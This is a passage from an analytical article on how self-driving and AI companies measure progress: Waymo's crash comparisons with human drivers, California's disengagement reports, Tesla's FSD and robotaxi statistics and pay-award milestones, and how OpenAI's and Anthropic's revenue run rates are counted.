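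Finally, F has to stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo drove more than half of the 271.3 million miles after September 2025. Its safety page pools all versions because smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and Waymo notes that recent miles dominate the total. Both points are fair, but people always judge a new version partly on the record of older ones. At the present pace, a version would have to stay in use for more than a year to collect 275 million miles of its own. The hardware changes as well. An August 2026 letter from Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), deals with Waymo's request to carry passengers in a new vehicle, the Ojai.

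A clean record is also the least demanding case. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its own failure rate precisely, or to show that it is better than human drivers by a given margin:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
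| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row would give the fleet an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a 50% chance is enough, the distance for deaths falls to about 5 billion miles.

Fortune (2016) reported Paddock's view that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That was right for deaths but too pessimistic for injuries, because Waymo's fleet turned out to be far safer than human drivers, and a large difference takes fewer miles to detect. Waymo has now driven far enough to meet every figure in the columns for injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release,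 holds up better. Nearly all of Waymo's evidence arrived after it had put the cars into service.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. It compares three more common outcomes, and counts a crash whoever was at fault. These are the results to the end of June 2026, with rates per million miles:

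| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag inflates | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

Waymo's crashes come from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The human baseline takes more work:

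1. Waymo's researchers take police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They adjust for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so they give each district the same weight in the human rate as it has in Waymo's own driving.
3. For injury crashes, they add an estimate of those that never reach the police. NHTSA puts these at 32% of the total.

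The researchers also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits another car has one crash in 100 miles, which looks twice as bad, although all three drove 100 miles before colliding. Counting crashed vehicles gives all three the same rate. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so an analyst who counted crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

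The adjustment for unreported crashes affects Waymo's reduction in injury crashes less than location does. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The reduction depends on the local human drivers as much as on Waymo's software. The human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though its own rate is lower in Phoenix.

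The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes for its cars, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If the human baseline is exact, the true reduction could still be anywhere between roughly 85% and 99% because of chance. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three serious crashes missed this way would lower the reduction to about 90%. That would still be a very large difference, but changes between editions like the rise from 94% in March to 95% in June are too small to count as progress.

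Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. That is a smaller reduction than the 82% Waymo reports, but the IIHS figure covers an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries, so the two don't contradict each other.

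Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's page shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. The most likely explanation is that the IIHS had very little data from Austin. By June 2025, six months after the study period ended, Waymo had driven only 3.2 million rider-only miles in the city. The total has since passed 21 million.

### What critics say about the comparison

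When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, Waymo. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the comparison, as is common, because Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, where the margin of error barely changes whether the human comparison covers 100 million miles or many billions.

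A better objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors. Infobae cites critics who suspect that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars already have.

Waymo has two replies to this. The first is a study of insurance claims with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The second reply is that emergency braking mainly helps a car avoid hitting the one ahead, and halves such crashes, while Waymo's largest reductions are in other kinds of crashes. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would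 have had about 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%.

These replies address the cars but not the drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its data show that replacing the present mix of drivers with its software would prevent many injuries, which is what a city needs to know. But an 82% reduction relative to all drivers doesn't show whether the software drives better than a careful person, which matters more for a claim about human-level AI.

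Waymo concedes that empty cars lower its injury count a little, since nobody inside them can get hurt. But the count also includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that safety dashboards can work as public relations and play down unusual failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's crash data partly address this by including crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo stopped in the road. They don't include stops that only delay traffic, even for twenty minutes. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out such vehicles too. This is necessary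 for a fair comparison, but it excludes cases in which a Waymo does something odd and two other cars collide. Koopman is right that the dashboard can't establish how well the cars behave in traffic, even if its injury figures are sound.

Quoting raw crash counts is the opposite error. Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months from the federal reports. These reports include any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and the count is given without the number of miles driven. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such contacts, so there is no comparable figure for them.

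Despite his institute's favourable result, IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously. Researchers can look up Waymo's crashes in a federal database, but they have to rely mainly on Waymo's own downloadable data for the miles driven in each city.

To study deaths, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Kalra and Paddock recommended this kind of method. It is also a benchmark, so the most widely quoted outcome measure in self-driving still relies on a benchmark for deaths, the most important outcome.

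### What the total hides: California in the summer of 2026

California, which accounts for 55% of the miles on Waymo's safety page, requires operators of driverless taxis to file quarterly reports with the CPUC. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, goes through the figures for the third quarter. The second-quarter values for miles and rides below follow from the percentage changes he gives:

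| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miles | 28.2 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Miles without a rider | 11.6 million | 16.0 million | +38% |
| Miles with a rider | 16.6 million | 17.3 million | +4% to 5% |
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million | −3% |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |

Total miles (the first row) rose by 18% in the quarter, which overstates the growth in service to riders. The share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, so miles with a rider grew by only about 4% (1.18 × 52.1/58.9 ≈ 1.04). Roughly 85% of the additional miles had no rider. Multiplying the number of rides by their average length gives a similar increase in miles with a rider, about 5%, because rides fell by 3% but their average length rose from 3.93 to 4.25 miles.

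The quarterly figures also obscure a sharp recovery. July and August were weak, but September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, with about 1.53 million rides.

A taxi drives empty to reach its next passenger, and sometimes while it waits, repositions or returns to a depot. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, used the same state filings to study whether a larger service reduces empty driving. An earlier analysis that Hubbard cites found that the share of miles with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured. The share then fell in the third quarter, reversing about half of that gain. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than demand grew, moved some into position for new areas, or spread them less efficiently after a disruption to its freeway service, but he says the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

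Empty miles are about as good as occupied ones as evidence that the software can drive, since the traffic is the same, but they are no evidence that people use the service. Our World in Data (2025) publishes an alternative for California that multiplies passengers by distance and leaves out empty cars, so three people who share a 5-mile ride count as 15 passenger-miles. This measures transport better than total miles do, but it measures driving ability less well, because the car doesn't drive any better with three people in it. If the mileage total became a target, a company could raise it by sending out empty cars, an example of Goodhart's law. Nothing suggests that Waymo does this, and it would cost money, but readers couldn't detect it from the mileage total or the crash rate per mile. Empty driving doesn't account for the whole fall in collisions, which was about 41% per mile driven and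 about 29% per ride.

The total also excludes remote assistance. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, it can contact a human agent for more information. This differs from a disengagement, in which a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the quarter, or one every 206 miles. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would stop for assistance about 58 times.

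This figure could overstate or understate how much the cars depend on people. In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo distinguishes between help that its staff gave during a stop and help that the car needed to proceed. If some of the help was unnecessary, the true number is lower, but a count of stops also misses any help that a car received while it kept moving. The trend is easier to interpret. The rate was the same in both quarters, so the work of Waymo's remote staff grew in proportion to its miles. Driverless miles can still involve remote help, and at a constant rate, twice as many miles means twice as many stops for staff to deal with.

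The total can also keep rising while the operating domain shrinks. The operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which a driving system may work. Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and began gradually returning to them at the end of July, more than two months later. In the second quarter, which includes the start of the pause, the national total rose by 50 million miles, about as much as in the first, so the mileage figures did not show that Waymo's cars had lost access to freeways.

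In August the CPUC approved an expansion of Waymo's service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo's filing for the third quarter lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five counties. The expansion is potentially more important than another 50 million miles on familiar streets, because it would show whether the software can cope with places it doesn't know. But Waymo said it would introduce the service gradually, and the public version of the filing doesn't show the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell how much of the driving took place in the new counties. Waymo also notes on its safety page that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so a low crash rate there doesn't show how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

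Waymo's mileage can't stand in for its revenue either. Alphabet reports Waymo's revenue only as part of a segment called Other Bets, which also sells internet access. The segment took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier, while its operating loss rose from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Over the same year, Waymo's miles in California nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because other businesses affect the segment's revenue. The segment took in more two years earlier, $388 million, when Waymo was driving just over 1 million miles a week, as OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week* (2024) reported. Investors would need separate accounts for Waymo to find out whether each additional mile brings in more or less money.

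## Miles driven under human supervision: California's disengagement reports and Tesla

Before Waymo removed its test drivers, the public judged self-driving companies largely by how often test drivers had to take over, which California required companies to report every year. Tesla's customers now supervise its driving software on a far larger scale, and Tesla publishes their miles and crash rates. In both cases a person can correct the software's mistakes before they cause a crash, so the numbers measure the combined performance of the software and the person.

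### How California counted disengagements

The reporting requirement dates from 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology fails or when safe operation requires the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle".

The second situation calls for judgement about whether safety required the driver to take over. Dmitry Polishchuk, who ran the self-driving project of the Russian company Yandex, gave VentureBeat the example of a test driver who realises that an object blocking the right lane isn't going to move and steers around it. The driver decides whether to intervene, and the company then decides whether the intervention belongs in its report. Critics described a worse gap in the reporting, saying that a company might leave out a case in which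 a car ran a red light to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

Journalists divided each company's autonomous miles by its disengagements to get "miles per disengagement". For 2019, Waymo reported 1.45 million miles, with one disengagement every 13,219 miles. The Chinese company Baidu drove 108,300 miles with four cars and reported six disengagements, or one every 18,050 miles. A year earlier it had reported one every 205 miles. Taken literally, these figures mean that Baidu improved 88-fold in a year and overtook Waymo.

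Six disengagements are too few to support that ranking. Baidu could plausibly have recorded six if its true average were anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

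Comparing one company with itself is safer, but not by much. Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, split its 2019 report into halves:

| | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2019 | 328,285 | 43 | 7,635 |
| July–December 2019 | 502,755 | 25 | 20,110 |

At the first half's rate, Cruise would have had about 66 disengagements in the second half. It reported 25, and chance can't explain a gap that large. Cruise credited a combination of software upgrades and revamped testing procedures. Only the upgrades would make the cars drive better, and the ratio doesn't separate the two. Each of the following changes could have produced the whole improvement with identical software:

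- Easier roads. Suppose the software needs help every 5,000 miles downtown and every 50,000 miles in quiet suburbs. Cutting the downtown share of the driving from 62% to 17% raises the ratio from about 7,600 to almost 20,000.
- New instructions to test drivers. If Cruise had told them to give the car a few more seconds to sort itself out, and it did so in 41 of the 66 cases, 25 disengagements would remain.
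- A narrower reading of the rule. The drivers take over 66 times as before, but the company classifies 41 of those takeovers as precautions that safety didn't strictly require.

There is no evidence that Cruise did any of this to improve its number. Moving to busier roads can also hide progress. Aurora, another developer, had 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 and 10.6 in 2019, a fall of only 8%. But it said its cars had met about three times as many other cars per mile as the year before, and nearly ten times as many pedestrians.

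### What the companies said, and what happened to Cruise

The companies disliked the disengagement rate. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, compared highways to green ski slopes and chaotic city streets to double black diamonds. Embark, a self-driving truck company, had published a voluntary report the year before but declined to publish one for 2019 because it no longer used the rate internally. Aurora kept separate counts of takeovers in which the driver feared something unsafe would happen and takeovers ahead of situations the company hadn't yet taught the software to handle.

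Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, argued in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* that too few disengagements can mean a team is avoiding the situations it would learn from. A developer that minimises disengagements because the public is watching may therefore slow its own progress, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

Waymo also criticized the measure, despite having one of the best rates, writing that it gave no relevant insight into what Waymo's software could do or how that software differed from competitors'. This makes the criticism more credible than if it had come only from companies with poor rates, which had an obvious reason to attack the measure. Still, all of these companies would presumably have preferred to choose their own metrics.

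Disengagement reports can also miss rare dangers, as Cruise's later history shows. Cruise drove nearly four times as many miles per disengagement in late 2019 as in 2018, when the figure was 5,205. In October 2023 the DMV suspended its permits for driverless cars, after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The ratio was four years old by then, so the suspension doesn't clearly show that it failed as a predictor. But even a ratio from the week before would have been little help, because a situation that unusual might never come up in hundreds of thousands of test miles. The reports also became less informative as cars began to drive without help, because they didn't cover cars operating under deployment permits, which allow service to the public, and a car with nobody at the wheel has no test driver to take over.

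### California's new rules

The DMV has now dropped the measure. Its last annual release under the old system, in February 2026, covered more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. The state adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only technical failures and takeovers required for safety. Since even the regulator described the rule more broadly than it was written, it is very unlikely that different companies counted the same events.

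Companies must now report a takeover by a test driver only when the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes routine takeovers, but deciding which ones to report still takes judgement. If software in working order misjudges a cyclist and the test driver brakes, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

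Some of the other new measures need less interpretation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and miles travelled. In the version the DMV described in February, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. That version applied the braking rule only to testing. Sensors can determine whether an event meets these criteria, but a developer could still lower the count by making its cars brake more gently, which isn't always safer.

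Immobilisations matter more for cars that already drive without a human. Companies have to report them in both driverless testing and public service, so the state will learn about stranded cars that crash data leave out. Companies must also report mileage in both cases, which makes it possible to calculate immobilisations per mile. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the reporting duties vary with the type of permit and whether the car needs a driver, so comparisons between companies will still require care.

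### Tesla's two totals

California's reports left out almost all of Tesla's driving because companies didn't have to report on systems that need constant human supervision. For 2019, Tesla reported 12.2 autonomous miles on the state's public roads. The MIT researcher Lex Fridman estimated that in the same period Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software.

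Tesla's more capable product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Customers drove about 6 million miles with it in 2021, 670 million in 2023 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). The cumulative total passed 8.2 billion in February 2026 and 10 billion in May. By May, customers were driving 28.8 million miles a day with FSD, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). That daily figure is about three times the miles that all the companies testing in California drove in a year.

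In late November the total reached 18.0 billion miles, about 40% of them in cities. *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, reports that the cars send their mileage and driving mode to Tesla when the driver shifts into park. The total combines every version of the software and isn't limited to trips without driver intervention.

Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in May. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that safe unsupervised driving at scale might need roughly that many miles of training data, because rare situations take so long to collect. Five months after the fleet passed that number, Tesla said that customers' cars might drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside zones where its own taxis already operate, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). This doesn't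 refute Musk, since he had said only that this much data might be necessary, not that it would be enough. But outsiders could infer little from the milestone about when the software would be ready.

Tesla's driverless total is much smaller than its supervised total. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff in the cars. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports 380,000 miles without safety staff by late July 2026 and 1 million by 3 September. The separate robotaxi counter passed 6 million miles on 24 November, when the supervised total was about 3,000 times as large.

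On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Suvrat Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether that included supervised driving or testing before the service opened. The sudden growth in the total suggests that Tesla may have changed what it counts. The total rose from 3.1 million on 18 October to about 6 million on 24 November, or about 78,000 miles a day. It then rose by another 4 million in eight days, or 500,000 a day. For the roughly 1,300 cars that Kothari cites, that is about 385 miles per car per day, which is a lot for a taxi on city streets. Until Tesla explains the jump, 6 million is the safer figure for driverless miles.

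These miles are few, but each is much stronger evidence about the software. Tesla reports no injuries, no inflated airbags and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in the 3.1 million miles to 18 October. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced more than about three events. If Tesla's estimates are right, its injury crash rate is at most about a third of the human rate, and its airbag crash rate is at most about 73% of the human rate. The record is still too short to show whether Tesla's cars hit pedestrians and cyclists less often than human drivers do.

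Those human estimates need to reflect the places where the taxis drive. According to UA.News, the taxis drive mostly low-speed routes that avoid highways and the more complex parts of each city. About two thirds of the 3.1 million miles were in Austin. The total excludes San Francisco because California requires a safety driver there.

Outsiders can't easily check what happened in Tesla's crashes either. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an analysis of 14 crashes in the federal database involving Tesla's Austin robotaxis, which were mostly supervised at the time. Tesla had the descriptions of all 14 withheld as confidential, while Waymo and its competitor Zoox publish theirs. The analysis estimated one crash every 57,000 miles by mid-January 2026. Its mileage is extrapolated, and federal reports include very light contacts, so the figure isn't comparable with Tesla's rates for serious collisions.

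### What Tesla's crash comparison measures

Tesla's best-known safety claim is that cars using FSD have about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives the figures behind it:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD, driver supervising | 5.1 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.3 million |
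| US average | 699,000 |

A later update, which Drive Tesla Canada covered in *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, listed 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. That sample is large enough that chance affects the rate by only a few percent, but it is difficult to work out what caused the rate.

Some of the credit belongs to the driver. Let p be the share of the software's would-be collisions that the driver prevents, and suppose that all the remaining collisions come from software errors. Without a driver, the distance between major collisions would be

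5.1 million × (1 − p)

If drivers prevent 90% of these collisions, the software alone would have one every 510,000 miles, or one every 51,000 miles if they prevent 99%. It would match the US average if p were about 86%. At any higher p, it would be worse than the average human driver, even though the supervised record is seven times better. We can't calculate p from the mileage and collision totals, but a count of interventions, which California's reports were meant to provide, would help to estimate it.

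The value of p could also fall as the software improves, because drivers may come to trust it and watch the road less. The collision rate might then stay the same, or even rise, despite the better software.

Another problem with comparing FSD with the US average is that manually driven Teslas already go 3.3 times as far as the average vehicle between major collisions. FSD multiplies that distance by about 2.2. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla itself acknowledges the average US car is more than 12 years old. Koopman, who also criticised Waymo's dashboard, dismisses Tesla's report as "marketing puffery".

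Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct and statistically valid one, because both groups are in the same fleet and report through the same telemetry. It also includes the US average because Teslas share the road with everyone else. For that average, Tesla used federal data on police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It chose this data because a broader federal database consists largely of minor crashes, about 72% of them with property damage only, and another covers only fatal crashes.

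That is a sensible choice among imperfect sources, but the two figures still cover slightly different crashes. The US figure includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, even one with only a scratched bumper if the other car was towed. Tesla's explanation suggests that it counts impacts severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints. This difference would make the US average look worse. Crashes not reported to the police have the opposite effect, because the US figure misses them while Tesla's telemetry would record them in its own cars. Tesla concedes that such limitations may skew the average in either direction.

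The other difficulty is that the federal data don't separate highways from other roads in the same way as Tesla's, so Tesla applied the proportions from its own manually driven fleet to the whole country. The resulting US figures for highways and for other roads are therefore estimates based partly on Tesla's data. Tesla argues that this fleet, with more than 3 million cars across every state, is reasonably representative, which may be true.

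The mix of roads alone can make FSD look safer than manual driving. Suppose any car, with or without FSD, has a major collision every 4 million miles on highways and every 1.5 million elsewhere. If 60% of FSD miles are on highways but only 30% of manual miles are, FSD averages 2.4 million miles per collision and manual driving 1.85 million. FSD then appears to go 30% farther between collisions, even though it is no safer on either type of road.

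Tesla's own breakdown suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because FSD does better on each type of road. For North America in 2025, EVWire reports reductions in major collisions of 45% on highways, 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban roads and 40% on local streets, apparently compared with manually driven Teslas. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they turn it off in a snowstorm, those difficult miles count as manual driving.

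The factor of 2.2 is more informative than the factor of seven. It is fair evidence that attentive owners crash their Teslas less often with FSD than without it, although drivers who use FSD may differ from those who don't. Even a perfectly controlled comparison couldn't establish how safely the car would drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Deployment counts in Elon Musk's pay award

Tesla has also attached a reward to the spread of this software. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk about 424 million shares over ten years, in twelve equal parts. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the agreement. To earn the first part, Tesla must reach a market value of $2 trillion and any one of twelve operational milestones. Each further part needs a higher market value and one more milestone. Eight of the milestones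 are profit targets and four count products, including 20 million vehicles and 1 million robots delivered. The other two product milestones concern self-driving:

- 10 million active FSD subscriptions. The daily number has to average at least 10 million over three consecutive months. Repeat payments count, and so does "a single payment to the Company for an indefinite period". Free trials don't count. One user with two subscriptions generally counts as two.
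- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. The daily number of robotaxis that are commercially operated by Tesla or on its behalf, "as part of a transportation service", has to average at least 1 million over three consecutive months.

The agreement defines FSD as an advanced driving system, whatever its marketing name, that can perform transportation tasks with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". It defines a robotaxi as a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transportation "without a human driver in the vehicle", or a successor intended to do substantially the same.

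Supervised software counts toward the subscription milestone, and the definition sets no minimum for price, use or safety. Someone who bought FSD outright years ago and never switches it on still appears to count. So do FSD customers whose cars have the older HW3 computer, which Tesla has said can't support unsupervised driving.

Tesla first gave investors the count with its results for the end of 2025, in a note that referred to the award. Electrek reported 1.1 million subscriptions, about 70% of them outright purchases. By the third quarter of 2026 there were 1.75 million, and monthly subscribers were a majority of paying customers for the first time, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). Tesla had meanwhile stopped selling FSD outright in most markets. Subscriptions can grow because the software improves, but also because of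 pricing, sales methods or approval in new countries.

The robotaxi milestone is closer to a measure of capability, because the car must work without a human driver inside. Tesla is very far from reaching it. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) cites Texas records of 811 authorised driverless Teslas, so the fleet there would have to grow more than 1,200-fold. The milestone's definition sets no minimum number of rides, miles or hours per car, and it doesn't address remote assistance or a safety monitor in the passenger seat. If customers lend their cars to the network, as Tesla plans, someone will have to decide whether a car that carries passengers for one hour counts for the whole day.

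Tesla's board, or a committee of it, has final authority to "interpret, count and calculate" the milestones. It must do so in good faith, with the approval of a majority of the disinterested directors who vote. One car can count towards three milestones, as a delivered vehicle, an FSD subscription and a robotaxi. This doesn't imply that anyone will manipulate the numbers. The three-month averages rule out a one-day spike, and Musk earns nothing from any count unless Tesla's market value is also high enough.

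From September 2028, Musk can also earn some of the shares based on market value alone if an event outside Tesla's control has substantially hurt its ability to reach one of the newer product goals. The agreement's examples of such events include wars, pandemics, and laws or government decisions that restrict FSD or robotaxis. It makes no exception for restrictions that a regulator imposes because it doubts that the cars are safe.

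## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is counted

Accounting rules limit how a company can count its revenue, but they don't cover the revenue run rate, the figure that AI companies announce most often. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they count sales through partners. In October 2026, two publicly available figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue differed by about $20 billion.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

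Recognised revenue is the amount a company records for a past period under accounting rules, as it delivers what customers paid for. If someone pays $240 on 1 December for a year's subscription, the seller recognises about $20 by the end of the month. A run rate, also called annualised revenue, scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, whether or not customers stay that long.

Anthropic bills most of its business by how much customers use Claude. Willison (2026) quoted a press account of its run-rate formula in May, and Anthropic later included the formula in its registration statement, the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. As National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains it:

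run rate = 13 × usage fees of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a year. A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so an extra weekend can't distort the result. But the formula magnifies anything else unusual about those four weeks. If customers spend an extra $100 million trying out a new model during that window, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, reports the filing's cautions that holidays can move the figure, that nobody has verified it independently, and that it isn't a forecast.

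Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Anthropic's recognised revenue for the year was about half that, at $4.585 billion.

This gap doesn't mean that either number is wrong. The run rate describes the size of the business in December, while recognised revenue adds up twelve months, most of them much smaller. The run rates that became public during 2025 make it possible to check this. The run rate was nearly $1 billion in December 2024, $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion by about the end of May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?*. Anthropic itself gave a figure of more than $5 billion for August when it announced a funding round. If the run rate rose in a straight line between these dates, the revenue of each period is the average run rate multiplied by the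 fraction of the year:

| Period in 2025 | Run rate at start and end | Average | Share of the year | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1 billion to $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 3/12 | $0.38 billion |
| April–May | $2 billion to $3 billion | $2.5 billion | 2/12 | $0.42 billion |
| June–August | $3 billion to $5 billion | $4 billion | 3/12 | $1.00 billion |
| September–December | $5 billion to $9 billion | $7 billion | 4/12 | $2.33 billion |
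| Whole year | | | | $4.13 billion |

The figure of $4 billion for July in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* fits the line between May and August.

The estimate is about 10% below the revenue Anthropic recognised, so growth explains slightly more than the whole gap. Rounding probably accounts for some of the 10% shortfall, since Anthropic's August figure was "over" $5 billion. The 28-day window could account for more, because a figure based on the last four weeks reflects the business about two weeks earlier, on average. If Anthropic already used this window in 2025, correcting for it adds roughly $0.3 billion and brings the estimate to about $4.4 billion.

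In its accounts, Anthropic recognised $2.545 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter. Four times that is $8.2 billion, close to the run rate of $9 billion.

There is a general formula for a company that grows by the same percentage every month. If its run rate at the end of the year is g times what it was at the start, then

recognised revenue / final run rate = (1 − 1/g) / ln g

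A company that doubles over a year at a steady growth rate recognises revenue equal to about 72% of its year-end run rate, and one that grows ninefold recognises about 40%. Anthropic's 51% is higher than 40% because its percentage growth was fastest early in the year. Comparing one company's run rate with another's revenue for the past year can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even if both figures are accurate.

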